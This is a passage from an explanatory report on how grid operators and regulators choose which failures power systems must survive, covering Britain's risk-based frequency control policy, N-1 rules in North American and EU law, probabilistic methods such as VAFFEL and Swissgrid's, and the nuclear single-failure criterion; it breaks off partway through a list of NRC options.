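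The people who set a margin may not be the ones who pay for it. The panel notes that NESO would take some of the blame for a blackout but bears none of the cost of buying too much, though the panel found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited this position. A margin with no stated basis is also hard to challenge, because outsiders cannot tell which errors it is meant to cover.

An analyst can show the uncertainty by reporting a range instead of a single figure. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of dangerous events, and the evidence is consistent with any *β* from 0.01 to 0.3. The probability that both miss is then between about 0.02% and 0.3%. If the limit is 0.1%, the pair passes at the low end of the range and fails at the high end, so the decision depends on how much of the range must fall below the limit.

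## Risk-based frequency control in Great Britain

Great Britain combines the two standards when it controls the frequency of its grid. The grid operator estimates how likely various losses of supply are and what it would cost to guard against them. It uses these estimates to decide which losses the grid must always survive. This policy followed a power cut in August 2019. The regulator took a year to approve the 2025 version, mainly because the operator had not explained its assumptions in enough detail.

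### Why frequency falls after a loss of supply

British power stations produce alternating current at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The large generators in conventional power stations all turn in step with this frequency. If one of them disconnects, the others cannot immediately produce enough extra power to meet demand. Energy stored in the spinning machines makes up the shortfall, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

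That stored energy is the grid's inertia. Engineers measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s), each equivalent to one gigajoule. Just after a loss, the frequency falls at a rate of

50 × *P* / (2 × *E*) hertz per second,

where *P* is the lost power in gigawatts and *E* is the remaining inertia in GVA.s. Doubling the inertia halves the rate, but it doesn't stop the fall. For that, something has to replace the missing power.

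Wind and solar farms connect through power electronics and do not supply this kind of inertia. When they produce most of the country's power, the operator may have to pay gas-fired stations to run and pay wind farms to reduce their output to compensate. The energy engineer Keith Bell reviewed the policy for Ofgem, the energy regulator. At the prices quoted in his *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), running one gas-fired station at 250 MW to provide inertia costs nearly £39,000 an hour.

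A cheaper way to limit the fall is a fast reserve called Dynamic Containment, which batteries currently provide. A battery must start to respond within 0.55 seconds of measuring a change in frequency and be able to reach full output within one second. Bell argues that any store of energy can do the job of inertia if it is large and fast enough. But a battery depends on measurement and software and can't supply power once it is empty, whereas a spinning machine responds automatically for as long as it stays in step with the grid.

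Four frequencies matter in what follows:

- 49.5 Hz is the normal legal minimum.
- 49.2 Hz is the lowest level the operator accepts after a loss that it has secured the grid against.
- 48.8 Hz triggers the first of eight stages of automatic load shedding.
- Below 47 Hz, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid would probably collapse.

### The power cut of August 2019

On 9 August 2019, a brief short circuit on one overhead line caused a voltage dip. Generators are supposed to stay connected through such a dip, but two large units disconnected. Many small generators on local networks disconnected too, probably because of their "loss of mains" protection. This protection is meant to switch off a generator that is cut off from the main grid, but a sudden change in frequency or voltage can also trigger it. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding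 disconnected more than a million customers.

A single line fault belongs on any N-1 list, but an engineer who simulated this one and assumed that generators would obey the rules would probably have recorded a pass. As in the Iberian blackout, equipment did not behave as the rules required. The grid had enough inertia that day, with 210 GVA.s against the minimum of 140 GVA.s then in force.

A national programme has since changed the protection settings on many small generators, and the operator has introduced Dynamic Containment. In 2020 the rules for operating the British grid also began to require a regular Frequency Risk and Control Report.

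### A report that decides what to secure

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which was part of National Grid until October 2024, writes the report. It consults the industry and submits the report to a panel that oversees the grid's security standard. Ofgem then approves the report or sends it back. Under the standard, NESO must use the latest approved report to determine which events must not lead to unacceptable frequencies.

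NESO sorts these events into three categories:

- **Single-unit losses.** One generating unit, interconnector or other large connection fails. NESO includes any small generators that would disconnect because the frequency changes too fast.
- **Network faults.** A fault on the transmission grid disconnects one or more units, along with nearby small generators whose protection reacts to the disturbance.
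- **Simultaneous events.** Two or more units fail together, or so close together that operators cannot secure the grid in between.

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) explains how NESO estimates the risk. For a given amount of inertia and reserve, a simulation finds the largest loss that can occur without the frequency falling below each threshold. NESO compares that limit with the possible losses in every half-hour of the year. It then adds up the probabilities of the losses that exceed the limit to get the expected number of times the frequency will fall below each threshold.

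To estimate how likely a single unit is to fail, NESO counts unplanned outages over three years and calculates a failure rate for each type of power station. For network faults, it uses past fault rates and line lengths. Simultaneous events are too rare and varied for either method, so NESO fits a statistical model to six years of records.

### The 2025 proposal

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) recommended cutting the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GVA.s. The new minimum allows for a loss of 1,800 MW, the largest NESO expects once bigger units such as the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station connect. To keep the frequency from falling faster than 0.5 Hz per second after that loss, the grid needs 90 GVA.s of remaining inertia (50 × 1.8 / (2 × 90) = 0.5). The lost unit would take about 12 GVA.s with it, so the grid must start with 102 GVA.s.

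The limit of 0.5 Hz per second leaves a margin below the 1 Hz per second at which most of the remaining loss-of-mains protection would act. It also gives the batteries time to respond. NESO assumes the frequency is already at 49.85 Hz when the loss occurs. The frequency would then take 1.3 seconds to fall to 49.2 Hz at 0.5 Hz per second, and the batteries should be at full output by then.

NESO compared four minimum levels of inertia. In each case, it assumed enough reserve to survive every single-unit loss, with nothing extra.

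| Minimum inertia | Expected fall to 49.2 Hz | Expected fall to 48.8 Hz | Annual cost of frequency control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA.s | Once in 7.40 years | Once in 26.09 years | £524m |
| 120 GVA.s | Once in 7.28 years | Once in 25.89 years | £266m |
| 110 GVA.s | Once in 7.25 years | Once in 25.83 years | £198m |
| 102 GVA.s | Once in 7.24 years | Once in 25.83 years | £170m |

Moving from 120 to 102 GVA.s saves an estimated £96 million a year. The risk stays almost the same because NESO would compensate by buying slightly more Dynamic Containment, for about £22,000 a year.

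This result depends on the assumption in NESO's model that every battery delivers its reserve, though at the slowest speed the contract allows. Bell points out that many installations may run similar control software, so one design error could affect them all. The model leaves out this kind of common-cause failure, which would matter more on a grid with less inertia.

NESO also cited its experience with the previous reduction, from 140 to 120 GVA.s, which it completed in June 2024. It estimated that this had saved more than £200 million by January 2025, and no reportable frequency event had occurred by the end of 2024. This is useful evidence about everyday operation, but half a year without a serious fall in frequency is weak evidence about events that the model predicts will happen once in several years.

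### Where "once in 23 years" comes from

The report also recommended holding 200 MW more Dynamic Containment than the single-unit losses require, up from 100 MW under the previous policy. The table shows NESO's estimates with 102 GVA.s of inertia.

| Extra reserve | Extra cost per year | Expected falls below 49.5 Hz | Expected fall to 49.2 Hz | Expected fall to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 2.85 a year | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years |
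| 100 MW | £1.61m | 2.56 a year | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years |
| 200 MW | £3.23m | 1.85 a year | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.84m | 0.5 a year | Once in 28 years | Once in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.45m | 0.05 a year | Once in 30 years | Once in 32 years |

The 2024 report estimated that frequency would fall to 49.2 Hz once in 29 years. NESO says the estimate changed to once in 23 years mainly because of a review of simultaneous events between 2019 and 2024. NESO had assumed that large simultaneous losses happened once in 20 years, but the review put the rate at 0.73 a year, about 15 times as high.

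The change from 29 to 23 years is smaller than the effect of this correction, because NESO also holds more reserve under the new policy. With the old policy's 100 MW, the new estimate would have been once in 13 years. NESO had been underestimating the risk by about half, and the grid had not become less safe.

Adding two rates derived from the supplementary report gives roughly the new figure. NESO assumes that the largest simultaneous losses, which would take the frequency below 48.8 Hz, happen once in 30 years, or 0.033 times a year. The other large simultaneous losses happen 0.73 times a year, and the extra 200 MW covers them 98.8% of the time, which leaves 0.009 a year uncovered. The total is 0.042 a year, or once in 24 years.

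About four-fifths of this risk comes from the assumption that the very largest losses happen once in 30 years. NESO's statistical model gave once in 272 years, but NESO chose the higher rate to be cautious. With the model's rate, the same calculation would have given a fall to 49.2 Hz about once in 80 years. The estimate for 48.8 Hz, also once in 30 years, comes almost entirely from the same assumption.

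The cautious choice is reasonable, because six years of records cannot establish the rate of such rare events. Since Britain privatised its electricity industry in 1990, automatic load shedding has operated twice, in 2008 and 2019, or about once in 17 years. The grid has changed over that period, so this rate is not a forecast either, but the estimate of once in 272 years looks optimistic in comparison.

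In the table, going from 100 to 200 MW costs about £50 million for each fall to 49.2 Hz avoided, and going from 200 to 300 MW costs about £200 million. If nothing else counted, NESO's choice of 200 MW would be right only if avoiding a fall were worth between those amounts. NESO calls 200 MW "the most balanced option" but does not give a value for avoiding a fall. A fall that stops at 49.2 Hz does not trigger load shedding, so most of the benefit would have to come from keeping the frequency further from 48.8 Hz.

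### A single-failure rule chosen by risk analysis

In daily operation, the policy works largely as a single-failure rule. NESO must hold enough inertia and reserve to keep the frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after any single-unit loss. The probabilities influence the earlier decisions about which categories of loss to secure in full and how much extra reserve to hold for the rest.

NESO considered adding all simultaneous events to the list. In the model, this would remove all the remaining risk. NESO estimated the extra cost at £20 million a year, about a fifth of the saving from lower inertia. It rejected the idea because the grid would sometimes need up to 3,000 MW of Dynamic Containment, far more than the market could supply. The price might also rise sharply, which the £20 million estimate does not account for.

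Under the British policy, unlike a fixed N-1 rule, cheaper reserve could change the list of failures that the grid should survive. In 2022, NESO estimated that securing simultaneous events would cost an extra £370 million a year, assuming it had to do so by changing the output of power stations. A fall in that cost would give NESO a reason to reconsider the list.

NESO compares a few options and recommends the one it judges to best balance cost and risk. The policy doesn't follow the expected-cost formula, because it doesn't put a price on lost supply. NESO may take extra precautions in severe weather, when failures are more likely.

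Combining the two standards has left the legal duty unclear. The grid's security standard still lists faults on single and double lines among the events that must not cause unacceptable frequencies. Under another paragraph, NESO must take the list from the Frequency Risk and Control Report, which recommends no additional measures to secure every network fault. Bell could not tell whether the second list replaces the first or adds to it.

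Suppose a short circuit disconnects both lines to a large power station and also causes many small generators nearby to disconnect. NESO told Bell that it would treat this as a network fault, so its policy would not necessarily secure the grid against it. But the standard appears to require NESO to secure the grid against such a fault. If one caused a power cut, investigators might be unable to determine whether NESO had broken the rules. Outsiders would then lose the ability to check compliance that a clear N-1 rule gives them.

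### What the first reviewers checked

NESO hired the consultancy Accenture to review the 2025 report before submitting it. According to NESO's *Integrated technical review* (2025), Accenture checked that staff had followed the documented process and that a sample of results could be reproduced. NESO's own assurance team wrote the tests. The review did not cover the model's code or the agreed methodology, because checking them would have caused "a very significant delay".

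A reproducible result can still be wrong, because running the same faulty code twice gives the same answer. Bell concluded that the Accenture review added little value, since it did not assess whether the data and methods were reasonable.

The industry panel did not provide a strong check either. In May 2025, four members voted for the proposal and three abstained. The abstainers mainly cited the complexity of the work and the specialist knowledge it required. One also mentioned the Iberian blackout, which had happened eight days earlier and was still unexplained. Bell argued that members who understood the engineering and had concerns should have voted against the proposal, and that those who did not understand it should perhaps not have been on the panel.

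Ofgem held its own consultation that summer and received 15 responses. Bell counted six in favour of the change and nine against. Critics wanted better evidence that the model was accurate, and many respondents objected to the speed of the change. NESO had planned to wait only five weeks between the two stages of the reduction.

### Bell's review

Bell supported the principle of weighing the cost of precautions against the probability and size of the disturbances they prevent, and thought Britain could probably reduce its minimum inertia without undue risk. But NESO had not published enough evidence for others to be confident of this. When Ofgem asked whether the risk was as low as once in 23 years, Bell found the question "impossible to answer" from NESO's published work.

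One problem was that the report validated its simulations against only three real disturbances. The simulations for December 2023 and March 2025 were fairly close to the recorded frequency. For August 2019, even the simulation closest to the real conditions did not match the record, and the report did not clearly explain why. The report had assumed present-day reserves, which may account for some of the difference.

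The model also calculates one frequency for the whole country, but during a disturbance the frequency differs slightly from place to place, so protection may disconnect small generators in one region but not another. Bell accepted that a simple model can be useful if its other assumptions are cautious enough to allow for this, but wanted NESO to show that they were.

The risk of simultaneous events was harder to estimate. Multiplying the failure rates of separate units would understate it, because one fault can disconnect several units, as in 2019, and high winds can shut down many wind turbines. NESO instead counted occasions when two or more units failed within ten minutes, but Bell thought its description suggested that it had in mind separate failures inside power stations rather than network faults with several consequences. Counting past events includes some effects of shared causes,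 but it cannot show whether those causes are becoming more common.

Bell also questioned whether automatic load shedding would still work. Disconnecting a district now also disconnects its solar panels and other small generators, so it may relieve the grid much less than intended. NESO's estimates stop at the point where load shedding begins, so they leave out the chance that load shedding fails and the whole grid collapses.

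Finally, NESO's method estimates how often each threshold will be crossed, but NESO had no agreed limit on how often is acceptable. Bell suggested that the industry discuss which combinations of probability and impact are acceptable, perhaps giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### Ofgem's two decisions

In December 2025, Ofgem declined to approve the report. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) explains that the regulator could not form an opinion, mainly because NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions. Ofgem told NESO to return by 31 March 2026 with clearer evidence on the simulations and probabilities, a review of the Dynamic Containment market and a new plan for reducing inertia.

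NESO left its recommendations unchanged but supplied more evidence for them. A second consultancy, Industrial Systems and Control, had rebuilt the frequency simulation in different software and obtained the same results. This was a better check than Accenture's, because it could reveal errors in the original program. But it tested only how the frequency responds to a given loss, while the once-in-23-years figure depends mostly on how often the largest losses occur.

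NESO also listed its cautious assumptions, such as treating simultaneous failures as happening at the same instant, although they are usually seconds or more apart. It disclosed that the last full review of the load-shedding scheme was in 2001, and promised a new one starting in 2026.

Under the new plan, NESO will first lower the minimum to 110 GVA.s and observe the grid for at least ten weeks. Before lowering it to 102 GVA.s, NESO aims to have at least 20 half-hours of operation between 110 and 120 GVA.s and to assess at least one major disturbance at low inertia. It can extend the trial or return to the previous minimum if problems appear. Ten hours of operation may reveal faults in everyday control but are too few to test an estimate of once in 23 years.

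Ofgem approved the policy on 28 May 2026. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) concludes that NESO has now explained its assumptions sufficiently. Neither decision sets a limit on how often load shedding may occur, so Bell's question about acceptable risk remains unanswered.

Ofgem's two decisions also give different figures for the existing risk, so they do not provide a clear baseline for judging the change. In December, Ofgem put the risk of frequency falling to 49.2 Hz under the 120 GVA.s policy at once in 23 years, but in May it put the same risk at once in 7.3 years. NESO's 7.3-year figure assumes no extra reserve, although the policy in force already included 100 MW. Based on NESO's other estimates, the risk with that reserve was about once in 13 years.

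NESO had estimated the £96 million saving for 2025/26, but approval came too late for that year. Its preliminary estimate of the saving for 2026/27 was £67 million.

In March 2026, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) suspended that year's report because NESO was still revising the previous one and needed about six months to prepare another. The next report is due by 1 April 2027. Until Ofgem approves it, NESO must follow the 2025 policy, whose estimate for simultaneous events is based on records that end in 2024.

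## How grid regulators have treated the two approaches

Ofgem approved a policy that uses probabilities to choose which failures Britain's grid must survive. Regulators in North America and the EU have given probability a smaller role. They made versions of N-1 legally binding. The EU then ordered its grid operators to develop a common probabilistic method to use alongside N-1, and the operators must propose it by the end of 2027.

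### From voluntary standards to penalties in North America

On 9 November 1965, a blackout cut off power to 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Ontario. A bill introduced in 1967 would have created a council to coordinate the power industry. Congress did not pass it, but according to NERC's own chronology, the bill prompted the industry to set up a council itself. The industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which became today's NERC, on 1 June 1968.

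The council worked with regional utilities on common but voluntary standards. By the late 1990s, according to a legal note published by Mondaq (2005), many people wanted an organisation that could punish utilities for ignoring the standards. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces draft bills for a mandatory system back to 1998. NERC's rules were still voluntary when FirstEnergy broke them on the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout, and Congress acted only after that.

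The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards mandatory in the United States. According to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*, the act followed a recommendation by the US-Canadian task force on the blackout and allowed penalties under FERC's authority. Power Magazine dates the start of mandatory standards to 18 June 2007, 39 years after the industry founded its council.

The act changed the consequences of breaking a standard more than it changed the kind of test the standards used. In 2014, Haarla and colleagues found that NERC's requirements still used no probabilities. NERC published guidance on probabilistic assessment and collected data on equipment availability from 26 areas, but planners used probabilistic methods mostly to check whether there would be enough generation. Only some companies had applied them to transmission lines.

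An N-1 test is easier to enforce than a probabilistic rule because outsiders can repeat it. An auditor would need independent data and a second model to show that a planner had underestimated a probability. One of the nine European operators in the GARPUR survey said that the difficulty of monitoring compliance was an obstacle to probabilistic rules.

### N-1 in EU law

The EU's regulation on grid operation took effect on 14 September 2017 and applies directly in every member state. It requires operators to run the N-1 test and prepare remedies for any violation of the limits. National regulators supervise the operators and can penalise them under national law.

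The regulation leaves many technical details to methods that the operators write together. The national regulators must approve each method unanimously. If they cannot agree within six months, or if they jointly ask for help, ACER decides.

One of these methods must cover risk assessment. According to *A transition roadmap towards probabilistic reliability management* (Rekinger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2017), the regulation asks for common principles for judging the probability and impact of exceptional contingencies, in which a single fault removes several elements. Operators must add such a contingency to their list if its probability exceeds a common threshold. EU law therefore uses probability to decide what N-1 covers, much as Britain does.

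### The operators' first proposal

The operators submitted their proposal in September 2018. They committed to identify, by the end of 2019, the data they would need for risk assessment, and to publish one progress report on that work by the end of 2021. The proposal contained no plan for developing a probabilistic method.

In December 2018, the national regulators unanimously referred the proposal to ACER. ACER's *Decision No 07/2019* (2019) records their objection that the proposal lacked detail on probabilistic risk assessment, uncertainty in forecasts, and coordination between the regional centres that support national operators. They also thought the timetable lacked ambition.

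ACER agreed that the operators had to do more. It argued that the regulation "specifically requires a probabilistic approach for risk assessment". Article 44 of the final methodology, which ACER adopted in June 2019, sets four deadlines:

- Within nine months, the operators had to identify the data they needed.
- Within 21 months, they had to set up systems for collecting and processing it.
- By the end of 2021, and every two years after that, they must report on progress.
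- By 31 December 2027, they must propose a common method for probabilistic risk assessment.

ACER chose the distant final deadline because the operators had warned that the change would be difficult. The deadline is only for a proposal, which the regulators must approve before the method becomes part of the rules. Article 44 sets no date for using the method in control rooms.

### What the common method would calculate

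ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) describes a design in which the risk of a contingency is its probability multiplied by its impact, and an operator can add up these risks for a whole region.

For the probabilities, ENTSO-E planned to start by testing a method called VAFFEL, which the Norwegian operator Statnett developed for overhead lines:

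1. Calculate the average yearly failure rate of all lines at a given voltage.
2. Adjust that rate for each line according to its own record of failures.
3. Use past weather at each tower to work out how the chance of failure rises with the severity of the weather. Do this separately for each segment of the line.
4. Apply the weather forecast to every segment and calculate the chance that at least one of them fails in a given hour.

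Suppose a line has 200 segments, and in calm weather each has a one in ten million chance of failing in an hour. The line's chance of failure is then about 0.002% an hour, or roughly one failure every six years. If a storm raises the hourly chance to one in 1,000 for 20 exposed segments, the line's chance of failure rises to about 2% an hour, a thousand times higher. These figures are illustrative and assume that segments fail independently once the weather is known.

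VAFFEL leaves out cables and transformers. It also does not account for wind direction or where along a line past failures happened, so it could miss a stretch that fails repeatedly for local reasons.

To estimate the impact, a regional centre would simulate the contingency and the response of automatic equipment. If anything were still outside its limits, the simulation would disconnect it and repeat the calculation until the grid settled or a cascade began. If the grid settled, each national operator would estimate how much energy its users would lose, which depends on how quickly it can restore supply, and multiply that amount by the value of lost load.

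If a cascade begins, the method skips this calculation and assigns a "very high or infinitive" impact. An infinite impact would make the risk infinite however small the probability, so the operator would have to prevent every cascade found in the simulation, whatever the expense. For those contingencies, the method would work like a single-failure rule. With a very high but finite impact, the operator could accept a sufficiently unlikely cascade, but someone would have to choose the figure. In 2023, ENTSO-E had not yet decided at what point a series of disconnections counts as a cascade.

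### The data and limits still missing

The first progress report, in 2021, dealt mainly with what data to collect and how to define a disturbance, so that operators in different countries would count the same things. By 2023, ENTSO-E had a shared system for uploading the data. More than 80% of the operators that answered its survey that year said they were at least partly ready to report in the new format.

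The records were less complete. Twenty-nine operators had supplied data on disturbances in 2021, but only 22 had so far for 2022. Some lacked the staff or had not collected the data. Too many of the recorded faults had an unknown cause. There was also little information on lines between 100 and 150 kV, because many transmission operators do not own or supervise them.

Nine of the 21 operators in the survey recorded the weather at the time of a failure. Researchers can look up missing weather in a European database that goes back to 1959 if they know where and when the failure happened, but a missing cause is harder to recover. When assessing grid security, eight operators calculated how much energy users would lose, and only five of them used the common definitions.

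The operators had also not agreed on an acceptable level of risk. ENTSO-E expects the first use of the method to show how much risk they already accept under N-1, which would help them agree on a limit. This is a practical starting point, but because N-1 produces different levels of risk in different places, a limit based on current practice could preserve a level that nobody deliberately chose.

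Rekinger and colleagues, summarising the GARPUR project in 2017, wanted more probabilistic approaches to replace N-1 gradually. In 2023, ENTSO-E explicitly told operators not to see the probabilistic method as a replacement. In its announcement of the third report, published in 2025, ENTSO-E listed advances in data collection, impact assessment and the testing of probability calculations, but still described the method as complementary to N-1.

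Using both methods avoids a sudden change but limits the savings. If every plan must still pass N-1, a probabilistic assessment can help an operator choose among the plans that pass, or show that one of them needs extra precautions. It cannot let the city with two lines import 150 MW in good weather. ENTSO-E suggests that a grid might count as secure even if a sufficiently unlikely contingency would cut off some users, but the N-1 rules would have to allow this.

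### Swissgrid's plan

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, plans to use its own probabilistic assessment at every stage from operational planning to real-time operation. Its method produces many possible patterns of generation and demand and preserves the correlations between them. It estimates the probability of each contingency from six years of failure and maintenance data, adjusting the rates for lines by length and region. It then simulates the cascades that could follow.

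The result is a traffic-light rating based on a weighted sum of scores for problems such as overloaded equipment, abnormal voltage and lost supply. Operators can use it to see which planned outage or cross-border flow contributes most to the risk. But they cannot compare the score directly with the cost of a precaution, because it is not measured in money.

Swissgrid tested the probabilistic method on a real case in which it had planned to take equipment out of service. The usual analysis, which used a single forecast, had found no problem, but congestion appeared on the day and staff had to cancel the work. The probabilistic method would have given advance warning.

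This case shows the value of considering more than one forecast, but an operator could also do that by running the N-1 test on many forecasts, so it is weaker evidence for using failure probabilities. One case also cannot show how often the method would delay maintenance that could have gone ahead safely.

### Why operators keep N-1

The 2014 GARPUR survey asked nine European operators what they would gain from a probabilistic standard and what obstacles they saw to adopting one. The table lists their most common answers to each question.

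| Expected benefit | Operators | Obstacle | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient use of the grid | 8 | Too laborious or too slow | 7 |
| An estimate of how reliable the grid is | 7 | Too little reliable data | 6 |
| Less capacity held in reserve | 6 | More uncertainty about which consequences are acceptable | 4 |
| More capacity for the electricity market | 6 | Regulation | 3 |
| Easier to connect wind and other variable sources | About half | Hard to justify to society | 2 |

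The two most common obstacles, lack of data and lack of computing power, are practical and should shrink as records and computers improve, but progress has been slow. Haarla and colleagues quote a 1996 textbook that had already dismissed both as outdated excuses. Operators gave much the same reasons in 2014, and in 2023 ENTSO-E still listed data quality, complexity and cost among the main challenges. Even if one operator has adequate records of its own grid, a common European method needs comparable records from dozens of operators.

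Complexity also makes decisions harder to defend. At a GARPUR workshop in April 2014, some participants said a new criterion must not be a "black box". Operators have to explain their decisions to regulators and the public, and "the grid can survive the loss of any one line" is easier to explain than an expected cost based on thousands of simulations. ENTSO-E also notes that N-1 is easier to understand and therefore to trust.

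One operator objected that minimising risk for the whole system could be unacceptable to some individual users, whereas N-1 is acceptable to each of them. Better data would not answer this objection. Heylen and colleagues' results support the concern, since the unconstrained criterion concentrated interruptions on a few users in the stressed five-node grid.

Operators are also satisfied with the results of N-1. Rekinger and colleagues, who favour a probabilistic standard, accept that N-1 has so far provided a satisfactory level of security. Five of the nine operators in the survey saw no gaps in what their existing methods cover, but all nine said it was useful or important to estimate reliability from probabilities and consequences. An operator may trust N-1 to exclude bad plans and still want help choosing among the rest, which one operator named as the most important benefit of such estimates.

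A good record under N-1 offers only limited reassurance. Operators have added requirements to the rule after studying past disturbances, so the record partly reflects those additions. The survey also predates the Iberian blackout by 11 years, and the growth of wind and solar power has since changed how grids behave.

GARPUR tried to build trust in the probabilistic approach by testing it alongside N-1. In the control room of Landsnet, Iceland's grid operator, a prototype calculated risks fast enough for staff to use in real time. Its results added useful information to the N-1 analysis and agreed with the operators' experience. That agreement may persuade staff to accept the method, but it does not show that they would make better decisions with it.

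### Places where cost decides what to build

Some regulators already let planners weigh reliability against cost. New Zealand combines an economic test with N-1, as Haarla and colleagues described in 2014. Across the whole grid, planners compare the cost of an investment with the value of the reliability it adds. The core grid, meaning the parts where a failure would affect more than 150 MW, must also meet N-1 as a "safety net", regardless of the result of the economic test. The Australian state of Victoria also uses an economic test, but without this safety net.

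For example, suppose a spare transformer would cost $2 million a year and prevent a loss of 40 MW for 20 hours once in five years. It would save an average of 160 MWh a year, worth $1.6 million at $10,000 per MWh, so the economic test would reject it. If the loss were 200 MW, the transformer would save $8 million a year and pass. The safety net matters when a large failure is so rare that the economic test rejects the investment. If the 200 MW loss happened once in 50 years, the transformer would save only $0.8 million a year, but New Zealand's planners would still have to guard against the loss.

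The savings from such a policy are hard to measure, because nobody builds the grid that strict N-1 would have required. Statnett's €130 million, for instance, is the difference between two plans, and it could build only one of them. A 2010 review by an international group of grid engineers, summarised by Haarla and colleagues, listed as a drawback of the probabilistic approach that its benefits are difficult to measure. Customers value reliability differently, and an investment may be useful mainly in a rare disaster that never happens.

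Norway has done more than most countries to collect the data that an economic test needs. Network companies have had to record and report interruptions since 1995. In 2001 the regulator added the cost of those interruptions to the companies' financial incentives, which gave them a financial reason to care about expected interruption costs. The regulator calculates the cost from surveys of six groups of customers and adjusts for each interruption's timing and length.

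ENTSO-E singles out Statnett and Landsnet as operators that already calculate failure probabilities. Both are outside the EU, as is Swissgrid. ACER's 2019 decision is not addressed to any of the three, so it probably did not lead them to develop their methods.

N-1 remains Norway's main rule for transmission, but the operating policy allows limited exceptions. With the grid intact, a failure may cut off up to 200 MW for an hour. During maintenance, the limit is 500 MW for two hours. No connection point should lose supply more than twice a year. Ofgem has not set such numerical limits for load shedding in Britain, and ENTSO-E had not set any for its common method by 2023.

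## Nuclear power and aviation, where both standards apply

American regulators of nuclear power and aviation have combined a single-failure rule with numerical risk targets for decades, while European grid operators are still designing a probabilistic method to use alongside N-1. For most reactors, the single-failure rule is a legal requirement and the risk targets are policy goals. For large aircraft, both are requirements, but the single-failure rule applies only to failures that could cause a catastrophe.

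### The nuclear single-failure criterion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes general design criteria for reactors in an appendix to its licensing rules. Several of these criteria require a safety system to do its job "assuming a single failure". The appendix defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one occurrence causes several components to fail, those failures count as a single failure.

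Criterion 35, which covers emergency cooling of the reactor core, shows how this works. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. To show that the emergency system is adequate, an engineer makes several assumptions at once:

1. A pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water.
2. The plant has no power from the grid and must use its own diesel generators. (The engineer also checks the reverse case, with grid power but no diesels.)
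3. One component of the emergency system fails, and it is the one whose loss does the most damage.
4. The remaining equipment must still cool the core. For conventional reactors, one of the limits is that the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

Suppose the system has two trains, each with a pump powered by its own diesel generator. If one diesel fails to start, its pump has no power, but this still counts as a single failure. The other train must be able to cool the core alone. If both pumps depended on the same diesel, the design would not meet the single-failure rule.

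Like NERC's P5 test for power grids, this test combines an accident with a failure in the equipment that should respond to it.

*Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found that searching for the worst single failure had made engineers study their designs systematically and had generally produced robust ones. But the criterion had not always made safety systems reliable enough. Redundancy alone may not protect a plant against common-cause failures, several independent failures, the loss of a supporting system or repeated human errors.

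### What probabilistic assessment added

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors. The team examined two American plants, traced the sequences of failures that could follow each initial fault and estimated the probability of each sequence. They put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

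A review group concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted. The study had emphasised this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse.

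Risk assessments and operating experience also led the NRC to add requirements for certain combinations of failures. One rule covers station blackout, in which a plant loses both grid power and its own emergency alternating-current supply. A plant can satisfy the single-failure criterion and still be unprepared for a blackout, because losing the grid and two emergency diesel generators takes more than one equipment failure. Another rule covers a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.

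In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for the maximum risk a plant should add to the lives of people nearby. It later added guidelines for the reactor itself, where risk is easier to calculate.

| What the goal or guideline limits | Level |
|---|---|
| An average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about one in 2 million a year |
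| Neighbours' risk of fatal cancer from the plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about one in 500,000 a year |
| Damage to the core | Once in 10,000 years per reactor |
| A large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate | Once in 100,000 years per reactor |

A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the core damage guideline would have about one such accident a century.

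The health goals limit harm to people, so a plant on a remote site could meet them even with frequent accidents. In a September 2005 letter, attached to the NRC's *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006), the advisory committee pointed out that these goals do not by themselves limit how often accidents happen. Most of its members wanted core damage and large releases to be safety measures in their own right for new designs. The letter also notes that existing plants must provide "adequate protection", the legal standard, but might not meet the health goals.

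The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines deterministic rules as those that assess safety without considering how probable an event is. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would use probabilistic risk assessment more widely, but as a complement to its deterministic rules. A low risk estimate could therefore support a change to a plant, but it did not automatically excuse the owner from the single-failure criterion.

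### The attempt to replace the criterion

In 2003, while reviewing its emergency cooling rules, the Commission asked its staff to consider a broader change to the single-failure criterion. The staff presented their work in SECY-05-0138, the NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005). It set out four options:

- **Keep the criterion** and consider changes only as particular licensing issues arise.
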